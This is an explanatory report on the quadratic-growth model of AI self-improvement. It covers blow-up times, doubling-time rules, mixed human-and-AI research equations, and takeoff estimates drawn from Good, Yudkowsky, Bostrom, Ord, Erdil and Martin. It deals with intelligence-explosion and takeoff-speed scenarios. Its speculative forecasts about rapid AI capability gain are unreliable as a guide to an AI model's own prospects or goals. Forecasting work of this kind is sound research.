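# Quadratic growth in AI self-improvement and what slow early progress says about later acceleration

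## What the model says and where the square comes from

The quadratic-growth model is a mathematical description of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. It consists of one equation:

dA/dt = kA²

Here A stands for the capability of AI systems, dA/dt for the speed at which capability increases, and k for a constant that sets the time scale. Capability rises at a rate proportional to its own square. The rise is slow while A is small, and the curve steepens as A grows until it is nearly vertical.

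"Quadratic" refers to the square of capability on the right-hand side of the equation above, not to growth as the square of time. A quantity that follows this equation overtakes every exponential curve, whereas one that grows as the square of time (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) eventually falls behind them all.

The model is of practical interest because of its slow phase. People who see slow or steady AI progress have to judge whether it could still accelerate sharply, and this is the simplest equation in which it does.

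### Good's feedback loop

The idea behind the equation goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

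His argument describes a loop but does not specify its speed, and such a loop can also peter out. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose that an amount of work w improves a system only by the logarithm of w, and that the system adds this gain to the next round of work. If w starts at 1,000, successive rounds give gains of 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915 (calculated for this text with natural logarithms), so the feedback adds almost nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers's condition for a lasting explosion is a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Even if this condition is met, the shape of the curve also depends on how long each round takes.

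### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity's growth rate, g, is its increase per unit of time divided by its current size. Its doubling time is how long it would take to double if g stayed constant, which is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. A system that improves by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, has a doubling time of about 6.9 years.

Kinds of growth differ in how g changes. Under linear growth the quantity gains the same amount every year, so g falls as the quantity gets bigger. Under exponential growth g is constant. Under hyperbolic growth g rises fast enough that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the blow-up time t\*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative covers all these cases with the formula dA/dt = kA^p, where p is the growth exponent (Ord writes r). An exponent of 0 gives linear growth,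 1 gives exponential growth, and anything above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. An exponent of ½ gives growth as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

The table, calculated for this report, shows four quantities that all start at 1 and grow at first by 10 per cent a year.

| Years | Linear (p = 0) | Square of time (p = ½) | Exponential (p = 1) | Quadratic-growth model (p = 2) |
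|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100.00 |

All four columns start with a doubling time of 6.9 years, but only the exponential one actually doubles in 6.9 years. The linear column takes ten years. The last column takes five because its growth rate rises, and it goes to infinity at year ten.

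A rising growth rate does not by itself produce a blow-up. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, whose solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called super-exponential, and hyperbolic growth is the kind with a vertical asymptote.

### Deriving the square

The square comes from multiplying two effects of capability. More capable AI systems supply more research effort, and if effort is proportional to capability it equals aA for some constant a. Each unit of effort also achieves more, and if this productivity is proportional to capability too, it equals bA. The speed of progress is effort times productivity:

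dA/dt = aA × bA = kA², with k = ab

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA, which is proportional to capability. If A doubles, twice as much effort goes in and each unit of effort yields twice as much, so capability increases four times as fast. Since capability is also twice as large, its growth rate doubles.

The effort factor is easy to picture if A measures the efficiency of AI software, as in the recent economic models that Ord examines. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power multiplied by A. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many.

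The productivity factor is a weaker assumption than it sounds. It means that a research team of fixed size and skill raises capability by the same percentage every year, say from 1 to 1.1 at the start and from 10 to 11 later on, which is ordinary exponential growth. The effort factor alone also gives exponential growth if each unit of effort always adds the same absolute amount, so the square appears only when the two factors are combined.

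Economists usually weaken both assumptions. In Charles Jones's growth theory, which Ord adapts to AI, doubling the number of researchers can less than double the output because they duplicate each other's work. An exponent λ of at most 1 on research labour represents this, and a second parameter β, above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour and computing power is held fixed, the growth exponent becomes p = 1 + λ − β. A value of 2 requires λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning no duplication and no increase in difficulty. Within this framework, the quadratic-growth model is therefore the upper limit and a poor central estimate. But the framework tracks how efficiently AI labour runs and leaves out how intelligent it is, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

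### The equation in Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Two well-known texts contain the square, in different notation and from somewhat different assumptions.

Yudkowsky started from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. He argued that this pace depends on the engineers rather than the calendar, so faster engineers should produce faster doublings. If the engineers themselves run on computers, the first doubling takes 18 months and makes them think twice as fast. The next doubling then takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and computing power becomes infinite after 36 months. His continuous version is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the amount of time the researchers have experienced.

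The square appears when that formula is rewritten in terms of computer speed s instead of experienced time y. The model assumes that each year of experienced time raises speed by a constant percentage, or ds/dy = s, and that experienced time passes in proportion to speed, or dy/dt = s. Multiplying the two (a step added for this text) gives ds/dt = s², with the same two factors as in the derivation above. Yudkowsky did not offer the formula's result as a quantitative estimate. He concluded only that research ought to go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking.

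Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more general formula in its fourth chapter, which is about the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In this formula, progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of capability.

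When the system does all the work on itself, optimisation power equals A, and everything then turns on recalcitrance. Bostrom's first worked case keeps it constant and gets exponential growth. The square appears in his second case, where recalcitrance falls as 1/A. (If it rose in proportion to A instead, the two would cancel and progress would be linear.)

He had a reason for the 1/A. Suppose that people apply a constant effort c and that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly as Moore's law and software advances together had delivered. Constant effort with exponential results implies that recalcitrance has been falling as 1/A. Bostrom then lets the AI's own contribution reach the human one, a moment he calls the crossover, and the equation becomes

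dA/dt = (c + A) × A = cA + A²

At the crossover the total effort has doubled, so the doubling time has dropped from 18 months to 9. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months because growth keeps speeding up. Capability is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months, and the blow-up comes at 18. This model still includes the human term cA, whereas the pure quadratic-growth model describes the later stage, when the AI's contribution is far larger than everyone else's.

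*Modelling Continuous Progress*, an online essay that builds on both texts, points out that the solution of Bostrom's equation is the derivative of the solution of Yudkowsky's. This is expected, because Yudkowsky's y measures experienced time and its derivative is speed.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also share a weak assumption, that the steady exponential of Moore's law came from roughly constant research effort. But Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in the report that Intel had to invest exponentially more researcher-hours and money in successive generations of chips. If part of the exponential came from growing effort, constant effort would have produced less than constant percentage growth, and the exponent is below 2. How far below is an empirical question. Bostrom called his two cases illustrations and wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not yet well characterised.

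### Infinity as the point where the model fails

The equation produces infinite capability on a particular date, t\*, but modellers do not read this as a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the quantity will become infinite; they expect the equation to stop matching reality before t\*. Bostrom likewise expected his assumption about recalcitrance to fail as a system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

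Exponential models have the same defect in a milder form. A population in an empty habitat grows exponentially at first, then slows as crowding increases, producing an S-shaped curve. The exponential still describes the early part well. By Ord's standard, a hyperbolic model succeeds if it fits some substantial stretch of the trajectory better than equally simple alternatives. That stretch may be short in time and still cover a very large range of capability. In the last rows of the table, for example, the final column goes from 10 to 100 in nine-tenths of a year. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign of where some unmodelled process must take over, and the blow-up time can be used the same way.

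### Two claims about a slow start

People who invoke the model in arguments about AI progress tend to run two claims together.

If capability, A, follows dA/dt = kA² and starts low, then mathematically it must grow slowly at first and steeply later.

The converse claim, that slow progress so far is a reason to expect a steep climb, does not follow from the algebra. A slow phase supports the quadratic-growth model only to the extent that it is more likely under that model than under its rivals, which also predict slow phases. After two years the columns of the table stand at 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25, which are too close to tell apart if capability can be measured only to within 5 per cent. The same numbers also do not justify inferring from a slow start that no acceleration will come.

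A slow start followed by a steep climb does not require the square either. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describes a scenario that begins at about the pace of 2020–2024, held back by time lags such as the years it takes to build a chip factory, and later reaches doubling times of months or less. In another of its scenarios, AI-driven software research first advances rapidly through about three factors of ten and then slows down. Bostrom describes an AI made up of specialised problem-solving techniques and a general reasoner. The reasoner improves quickly but at first does worse than the specialised techniques on every task. Its progress therefore doesn't show in overall performance, which stays flat until the reasoner overtakes them and then rises at the reasoner's pace.

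Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to show that understanding a process can support a forecast that its past record cannot. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps, and at each step the neutron level climbed and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing, although the earlier steps suggested it would level off again. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Fermi could predict this because he understood how many further neutrons each fission would produce. Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI, and that nobody in 2013 understood the improvement of cognitive algorithms well enough to predict it that precisely.

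## Working out how long the slow phase lasts

The equation dA/dt = kA² has an exact solution, which determines how long capability stays low and how quickly it climbs afterwards. The solution can also be used to calculate the time left from the current growth rate alone.

### Solving the equation

Suppose that capability is A₀ at time 0. Dividing both sides of the equation by A² gives

(1/A²) × dA/dt = k

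The left-hand side is the speed at which 1/A falls. So 1/A starts at 1/A₀ and drops by the same amount, k, every year:

1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

Turning both sides upside down gives the solution:

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

Capability becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, so the blow-up time is t\* = 1/(kA₀). In the last column of the earlier table, A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, so t\* is ten years.

If A measures the efficiency of AI software, 1/A is proportional to the number of chips needed to run one AI researcher. Suppose this number starts at 100 and, because 1/A falls in a straight line, drops by 10 every year. The first year's cut, from 100 to 90, lets a data centre run 11 per cent more researchers. The ninth year's cut, from 20 to 10, lets it run twice as many. The tenth year's cut would bring the number of chips to zero, which is impossible.

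Capability has risen by a factor m when 1/A has fallen to 1/m of its starting value, which happens at

t = (1 − 1/m) × t\*

The first doubling therefore takes half of the total time, the first tenfold rise takes 90 per cent and the first hundredfold rise takes 99 per cent. On the ten-year path, capability reaches a thousand times its starting level with less than four days left.

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. After any doubling, the time left until infinity equals the time that doubling took. This is why Yudkowsky's first doubling of 18 months led to infinity after 36 months.

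Ord's general formula for t\* helps explain these shares. A small gain in capability takes a time equal to the gain divided by the current speed of progress, and t\* is the sum of these times from the present level up to infinity. In the quadratic-growth model, progress at A = 10 is a hundred times as fast as at A = 1, so the same small gain takes a hundredth of the time, and nearly all of t\* passes while capability is still low.

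### The time left

The formula t\* = 1/(kA₀) holds whichever moment counts as time 0. Since the growth rate g equals kA, the time left at any moment is

time left = 1/g

A forecaster who believes the model needs neither k nor the level of capability, only the current growth rate.

Other growth exponents need one more factor. Repeating the steps for dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1, shows that 1/A^(p−1) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)) years. The growth rate is now g = kA^(p−1), so

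time left = 1/((p − 1)g)

The table, calculated for this text, applies the rule to a system that is growing by 10 per cent a year today.

| Growth exponent p | Years to blow-up | Years to first doubling | Years to tenfold rise | Years to hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1.39 | 26 | 6.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 6.7 | 20.6 | 36.9 |
| 1 | never | 6.9 | 23.0 | 46.1 |

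The blow-up date is very sensitive to the exponent p when p is close to 1. At the same growth rate, the blow-up is 200 years away if p is 1.05 and 50 years away if p is 1.2, although the first doublings look almost the same. The date is less sensitive to the growth rate g, because the time to blow-up is inversely proportional to g. If g is 8 or 12 per cent instead of 10, the ten years in the first row become 12.5 or 8.3.

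*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) works through an example with p = 2. Kendiukhov used processor performance as a rough measure of AI and assumed that it doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 0.46 a year. In his model, people do the engineering until AI matches them, and AI does it from then on. The blow-up comes 2.16 years after the switch, which is 1 divided by the growth rate.

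To date the switch, Kendiukhov assumed that human intelligence was 100 times the level of existing machines. At 18 months per doubling, machines close that gap in ten years, so the blow-up comes after about twelve. The factor of 100 is little more than a guess, since the estimates he cites for the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. But each tenfold error in the factor changes the date by less than five years, because machine intelligence grows exponentially until the switch. The 2.16 years from the switch to the blow-up do not depend on the factor. Kendiukhov offered the numbers only as an illustration, and he pointed out that one cannot tell from the trend before the switch how growth will depend on the engineer's intelligence after it.

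### Doubling times against the calendar

The rule for the time left leads to a second prediction. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, and g is 1/((p − 1) × time left), so

doubling time = 0.69 × (p − 1) × time left

The doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × (p − 1) days each day, so it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t\*. Over a year it drops by about 253 days if p is 2, 99 days if p is 1.39 and 25 days if p is 1.1. If p is 1, it stays constant.

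This is consistent with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The doubling time shrinks by less each time, but the doublings also come closer together, so the points stay on a line.

The estimate of the exponent p depends on where in its period each doubling time is plotted. Lecture slides on world population, RPI's *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), include a chart with each doubling time at the end of its period and then a corrected one with each in the middle. In a calculation for this text using the ten-year path (doublings of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years), doubling times plotted at the middle fall by 0.67 years per year, which implies an exponent of 1.96, close to the true value of 2. Plotted at the end, they fall by a full year per year, which implies 2.44. Both lines reach zero at year ten, so the mistake distorts the estimate of p but not of that date.

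The rule for the time left also requires the current growth rate. If p is 2 and capability has just doubled in five years, five years remain. Using the average growth rate over those five years, 13.9 per cent a year, would give 7.2 years, because that average describes growth at the middle of the doubling, two and a half years earlier.

A growth rate can rise without doubling times falling in a straight line. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth keeps speeding up forever but there is no blow-up. The doubling times at those rates are 6.9, 3.5 and 2.3 months, and the next is 1.7. They fall by less each month and never reach zero.

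### What a low growth rate rules out

In the pure model, we cannot infer from slow growth how high capability will eventually go. A system now growing by 10 per cent a year may be a thousand times as capable in just under ten years, whatever its present level. Two systems with the same exponent and the same growth rate have the same blow-up date, even if one is a million times as capable as the other.

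A low growth rate does mean that the blow-up is far off. If p = 2 and the blow-up is a year away, capability must already be growing by 100 per cent a year, a doubling time of about eight months. If the blow-up is a month away, the doubling time must be down to three weeks. Weaker feedback requires even faster growth beforehand, so with p = 1.39, a system one year from blow-up has a doubling time of about 14 weeks.

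So an observer who sees growth of 10 per cent a year and believes in the quadratic-growth model should not expect a blow-up next year. A blow-up that soon, at that growth rate, would require an exponent of 11, but the economic framework that Ord adapts to AI allows at most 2. People who argue that slow progress could turn into an explosion at any moment need a mechanism that this equation does not provide.

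The argument depends on the exponent staying the same. Ord's formula for t\* adds up the time needed at every level of capability above the present one, and no record of past progress covers those levels. He concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Such measurements still provide limited evidence.

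It also depends on the feedback being the only source of growth. *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model* (Halley, 2026) shows what can happen when it is not. In the model, a virus occasionally mutates into a more infectious variant, which can then mutate into an even more infectious one. Each variant on its own would grow exponentially. In Halley's example, the original grows by 4 per cent a day, and if there is no limit on the number of people to infect, total infections reach infinity after about 144 days.

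For most of that time the original variant accounts for nearly all cases. According to a calculation made for this text from Halley's solution, total infections grow by 4.0 per cent a day at the start, still only 4.2 per cent on day 100, but 26 per cent by day 140. On day 100 the rule 1/g gives 24 days left, but 44 remain. On day 140 it correctly gives 3.9 days.

The low growth rate on day 100 did not conceal an *imminent* blow-up, since the rule erred towards too early a date. But anyone who looked at the growth rate alone would have seen a hundred days of almost perfect exponential growth and had little reason to expect a blow-up at all. Human research could play the part of the original variant in AI progress. (In Halley's simulation with a population of seven billion, the acceleration ended around day 160 as the virus ran out of people to infect.)

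### Erdil's estimate for AI

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Ege Erdil tried to estimate how long a blow-up would take after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can substitute for human effort. He used data for 2021 to put numbers into the hyperbolic equation, and measured AI by the value of its output as a fraction of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy.

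His equation has two parameters: a rate constant corresponding to k, which he writes as r, and an exponent B, equal to p − 1. Before AGI, the speed of progress is kf^(1+B), where f is the amount people spend on improving AI, again as a fraction of GWP. After AGI, it is k(f + A)^(1+B), because AI's own output now counts as effort too.

The rate constant depends on the unit of time, and changing the constant stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis without changing its shape. B has no units and determines how abrupt the end is. With B = 1, the quadratic-growth model, growth from 100 times the starting level to infinity takes up the last 1 per cent of the time. With B = 0.5 it takes up the last 10 per cent, and with B = 0.1 the last 63 per cent.

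Because B has no units, Erdil thought it might be the same for self-improving systems that run at very different speeds, so he took it from economic history. His value of about 0.5 comes from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which fits a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to the history of GWP. As a rough check, Erdil noted that if the world economy was growing by 0.1 per cent a year around the year 1, the blow-up should have come 1,000/B years later. A value of 1 would put it around the year 1000, so B is probably smaller. But without the random shocks, his own value of 0.5 would put the blow-up around the year 2000, and it didn't happen then either.

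For the rate constant he used AI revenue of about $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of about $100 billion. As fractions of GWP, revenue rose by 0.0001 in a year in which investment was 0.001. Putting these into the pre-AGI equation gives

k = 0.0001 / 0.001^1.5 ≈ 3

Erdil then supposed that AGI arrived immediately and that the world spent all of GWP on improving it, so that A = 1. The growth rate is then 300 per cent a year, and the rule for the time left puts the blow-up 1/(0.5 × 3) years away, or eight months. Output first doubles after about 70 days. He took this as moderately strong evidence against a takeoff lasting around one month, provided that AGI arrives soon.

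Erdil himself called the assumption about spending "fishy", because buying so much at once would drive up prices. He doubted that the world could devote more than 10 to 20 per cent of GWP to AI. If spending were limited to those shares of today's economy, the same formula would give 18 to 25 months (calculated for this text). His figure of eight months would then apply only after the world economy had doubled two or three times, which he estimated would happen between 2060 and 2080.

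The essay therefore concludes that the later AGI arrives, the faster the takeoff, because a larger economy can put more resources into it. When Erdil drew the parameters at random from ranges he found plausible, half of the resulting takeoffs lasted between one month and one year, with a median of three months. But the middle of his range for the size of the economy when AGI arrives was a GWP about 90 times the current level. With the size implied by Metaculus forecasters' expectations, the median rose to one year, and half of the takeoffs lasted between four months and three years.

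The eight-month estimate is also fragile because Erdil measured progress when spending was a thousandth of GWP and extrapolated to spending a thousand times as large, so a small error in B has a large effect. Re-estimating k for this report from the same 2021 figures gives 19 months with B = 0.4 and about three months with B = 0.6. Those values of B are each only one standard deviation from his central estimate. With B = 1, the blow-up comes in under four days.

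Commenters questioned the essay's data and reasoning. One objected to a cost estimate that Erdil used in comparing AI spending with revenue. It put the total cost of GPT-3 at $100 million to $1 billion by assuming that a project costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. The commenter thought two or three times was more realistic, because developers now test their ideas on small models and train the large one once. Erdil replied that researchers' time also costs money, but he accepted that his revenue and investment figures were rather high and covered AI very broadly. If the investment that actually drove progress was a third of his figure and the rise in revenue was correct, k would be about five times as large and the eight months would shrink to under seven weeks.

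Another objection was that adding processors can't speed up a program indefinitely, because some of its steps must wait for others (Amdahl's law). Erdil agreed, but argued that his estimate already reflected such obstacles, since his k for AI was only 10 to 100 times the value for human civilisation. He also argued that researchers had found ways around such obstacles before by switching to designs that run better in parallel.

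The same commenter doubted that human labour limits chip production, because it makes up only 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil answered that an input's share of costs is a poor guide to whether it is a bottleneck. In a standard economic model of production, labour's share stays the same however scarce labour becomes, so labour can limit output even when it accounts for only a quarter of costs. The commenter conceded the point. Erdil's argument shows that labour could be the bottleneck but doesn't establish that it is.

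Erdil also considered a gradual transition, in which AI takes over research tasks over time. He modelled this by multiplying the exponent on AI's contribution, 1 + B, by a number ρ that rises from 0 to 1. With B = 0.5, the feedback becomes hyperbolic only when ρ passes two-thirds. In his simulations, growth in the year before the blow-up was typically between 30 and 70 per cent. Someone who applied the rule for the time left to those growth rates, with p fixed at 1.5, would have expected the blow-up to be three to seven years away.

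Unlike a fixed exponent, a rising one can therefore bring the blow-up much closer than the current growth rate suggests. Erdil still expected some warning. He gave a 95 per cent chance that AGI would have a big impact on economic growth years before the blow-up, and a 75 per cent chance that GWP would double within eight years before it first doubled within two. He gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would double within four years before it first doubled within one. He regarded how fast ρ was rising as perhaps the most interesting question his essay left open, but he had too little data to estimate it.

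## Adding human research and reading a slow start

The pure quadratic-growth model leaves out the people who do AI research. Suppose that their work alone would raise capability by a constant percentage every year, and that AI's own contribution comes on top. The equation becomes

dA/dt = gA + kA²

In this equation, g is the constant growth rate from human research alone. The overall growth rate at any time is g + kA, which starts close to g and rises with capability.

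Bostrom's equation for the time after the crossover has the same form, but it starts when AI already contributes as much as people do. Interpreting a slow start requires looking at the earlier period, when AI contributes only a per cent or two.

### The feedback ratio

The feedback ratio, x = kA/g, is the progress from AI divided by the progress from human research alone. The overall growth rate is therefore g(1 + x). If AI makes progress 10 per cent faster than human research alone would, x is 10 per cent.

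Unlike k, the ratio does not depend on the units of capability, and researchers can in principle measure it as a speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's development work, which would mean that x is above zero there.

The ratio also gives a short route to the blow-up time. AI's share of all progress is x/(1 + x), or about 1 per cent when x is 1 per cent and half when x is 100 per cent. Because x is proportional to A, it grows at the overall rate, so dx/dt = gx(1 + x). Dividing by x(1 + x) shows that AI's share grows at the constant rate g. The blow-up comes when the share reaches 100 per cent. If the ratio starts at x₀, the share has to grow by a factor of 1 + 1/x₀, which takes

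t\* = (1/g) × ln(1 + 1/x₀)

Capability along the way is

A(t) = A₀e^(gt) / (1 − x₀(e^(gt) − 1))

The numerator is what people would have achieved alone. The denominator starts at 1, changes little for a long time and then drops to zero. If x₀ is very large, human research hardly matters and the blow-up time reduces to 1/(kA₀), as in the pure model.

### A steady phase that hides the climb

If human research alone would double capability every year, and AI's contribution starts at 1 per cent of the human contribution, the blow-up is 6.7 years away. The table, calculated for this report, shows values along the curve.

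| Year | Human research alone | With feedback | Feedback ratio x | Doubling time (months) | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1% | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2% | 11.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 4% | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.6 | 9% | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 18.8 | 19% | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.4 | 46% | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 173 | 173% | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 6.5 | 91 | 863 | 863% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

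Halfway to the blow-up, after 3.3 years, the growth rate has risen only from 1.01 to 1.11 times the human-only rate. In the pure model it would have doubled by then. When the model includes human research, growth can look steady even though a steep climb is coming, because people supply nearly all the growth while the feedback is still building up.

The blow-up is 3.5 years away when x reaches 10 per cent and one year away when it reaches 100 per cent. While x is small it roughly doubles every year, so halving the starting value postpones the blow-up by about a year. Starting at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would put it 10 years away. A forecaster who is wrong about x by a factor of ten is therefore wrong about the date by only about 3.3 years.

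For a given ratio x, the time left before the blow-up is proportional to the human-only doubling time. If people alone would improve AI by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, each doubling would take 6.9 years and an x of 1 per cent would leave 46 years. When x is 100 per cent, as it was at Bostrom's crossover, the time left is one human-only doubling, which he took to be 18 months.

In the pure model, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. Here that rule underestimates the time left. At year three it gives 1.3 years instead of 3.7. It becomes accurate once AI dominates, and when x is 1,000 per cent it gives 48 days instead of 50.

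People who expect AI to automate AI research disagree widely about how large x will be. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that automated researchers might speed up yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance a laboratory gets out of the same computing power, by 20 per cent, double them or, in an extreme case it describes as unlikely, multiply them by ten. These outcomes correspond to x values of 0.2, 1 and 9. If the mixed equation held from then on, the blow-up would come after 2.6, 1 and 0.15 human-only doublings, respectively.

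The equation's weakest assumption is that g is constant. Human research effort has varied over time, and a laboratory that hires more people or buys more chips will see faster growth without any feedback from AI. A slowdown in human research could equally hide that feedback. In the example, if the human-only rate fell by about 7 per cent over the first three years, overall growth would be no faster at the end of that period than at the start.

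### What a steady record is evidence for

Bayes' rule determines how far an observation should shift belief between two hypotheses. It multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

After three years, the mixed equation with x₀ = 1 per cent predicts 8.6 times the starting capability, while plain exponential growth at the human-only rate predicts 8 times. If measurements of capability are typically off by 10 per cent, a measured rise of exactly eightfold is 1.3 times as likely under exponential growth as under the mixed equation (calculated for this text). Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely would then lower the probability of the mixed equation from 50 to 43 per cent. A measured rise of 8.6 times would instead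 raise it by the same amount.

Even this comparison makes the observer's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that g is known. Nobody observes the human-only rate separately, since the actual record already includes whatever AI contributed. A plain exponential that grows 2.05-fold a year also reaches 8.6 after three years, and it stays within 2 per cent of the mixed curve throughout. The same essay on automated research argues that AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so the public and policymakers might at first miss even a dramatic acceleration.

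Steady progress is much better evidence against strong feedback than against weak feedback. If x₀ were 10 per cent, capability would rise 27-fold in three years instead of eightfold. A pure quadratic curve with the same initial growth rate would reach infinity after 1.4 years. A slower quadratic curve could also rise eightfold in three years, but its three doublings would take about 21, 10 and 5 months instead of a year each.

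Suppose an observer gives each of these four hypotheses a 25 per cent chance, then measures an eightfold rise, again with a typical error of 10 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Predicted rise after three years | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 8 | 25% | 57% |
| Mixed equation, x₀ = 1% | 8.6 | 25% | 43% |
| Mixed equation, x₀ = 10% | 27 | 25% | almost 0 |
| Pure quadratic, same initial growth rate | infinite | 25% | 0 |

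The chance of any blow-up has fallen from 75 to 43 per cent, while the chance of the slow, hidden version has risen from 25 to 43 per cent. Two people can therefore both feel confirmed by the same steady record, one because acceleration has become less likely and the other because the particular acceleration they had in mind has become more likely. The hidden version became more likely only because the stronger versions were ruled out, and it is now slightly less likely relative to plain exponential growth than it was before.

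The equal starting chances are arbitrary, but other choices give the same pattern. Hypotheses that predicted visible acceleration by now lose nearly all their weight, and the others keep roughly the same proportions relative to each other. A record of steady progress is compatible with later acceleration but is hardly evidence for it, so the case for acceleration has to come from evidence about the feedback itself.

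### Feedback that switches on

In the mixed equation the feedback is present from the start and grows smoothly. Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress*, which dates from June 2020, adds a switch. In the notation used here, his model is

dA/dt = cA + s × f(A) × A²

The constant c is the outside world's effort, which corresponds to g, and s is the strength of the feedback. The new term, f(A), is the fraction of its capability that an AI system can apply to improving itself. It rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve whose midpoint is the level of capability that Martin identifies with AGI. A parameter d sets how steep the curve is. The feedback arrives all at once if d is infinite and builds up gradually if d is low. Martin based his choice of a logistic curve on the assumption that self-improvement would spread like most other technological capabilities, not on data about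 AI.

When he varied only d, growth rose above the exponential trend earlier in the gradual runs, and the transition was smoother. With d = 0.5, the system reached the AGI level after 1.5 of the model's time units. With a sudden switch it took more than 2, because the system had no help from AI before then. Changing the outside effort or the AGI level mostly shifted the curves earlier or later without changing their shape.

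In another set of runs, Martin made the feedback strong (s = 5) and set the AGI level at three times the starting capability. He then rescaled the results to the world economy, which doubles in about 23 years at its current pace. In the most gradual run, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one. In the sudden run, it took 23 years for each of the first two doublings, then doubled in about a year "out of nowhere". Martin called the rescaling irresponsible, and this was only the second set of parameters he had tried, so the runs illustrate a possibility rather than provide estimates.

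The feedback ratio helps explain them. In the sudden run, x jumps from zero to 15 at the switch, which leaves 9 per cent of a human-only doubling before the blow-up (calculated for this text). With s = 0.1 and the same AGI level, x would jump to 0.3, leaving 2.1 doublings. Martin also found a much slower takeoff with s at 0.1, even when the feedback arrived fairly abruptly. Feedback that begins suddenly produces a sudden explosion only if it is also strong enough to raise x well above 1.

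If the switch is sudden, we also can't use the past record to tell this model from plain exponential growth. Their predictions are identical until the switch, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however precise the measurements are. Gradual feedback would produce at least a slight deviation from exponential growth in the past record.

### Gradual and still hyperbolic

Martin built his model to represent a disagreement that people often describe as "slow" versus "fast" takeoff. His earlier post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, which those labels conflate.

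Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of continuous progress, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build it first, and that this version would already transform the world. For AI research, this implies that AI will speed up the work slightly before it speeds it up a lot, and a lot before it speeds it up radically. In the mixed equation, x has to pass through 1, 10 and 50 per cent on its way to 100.

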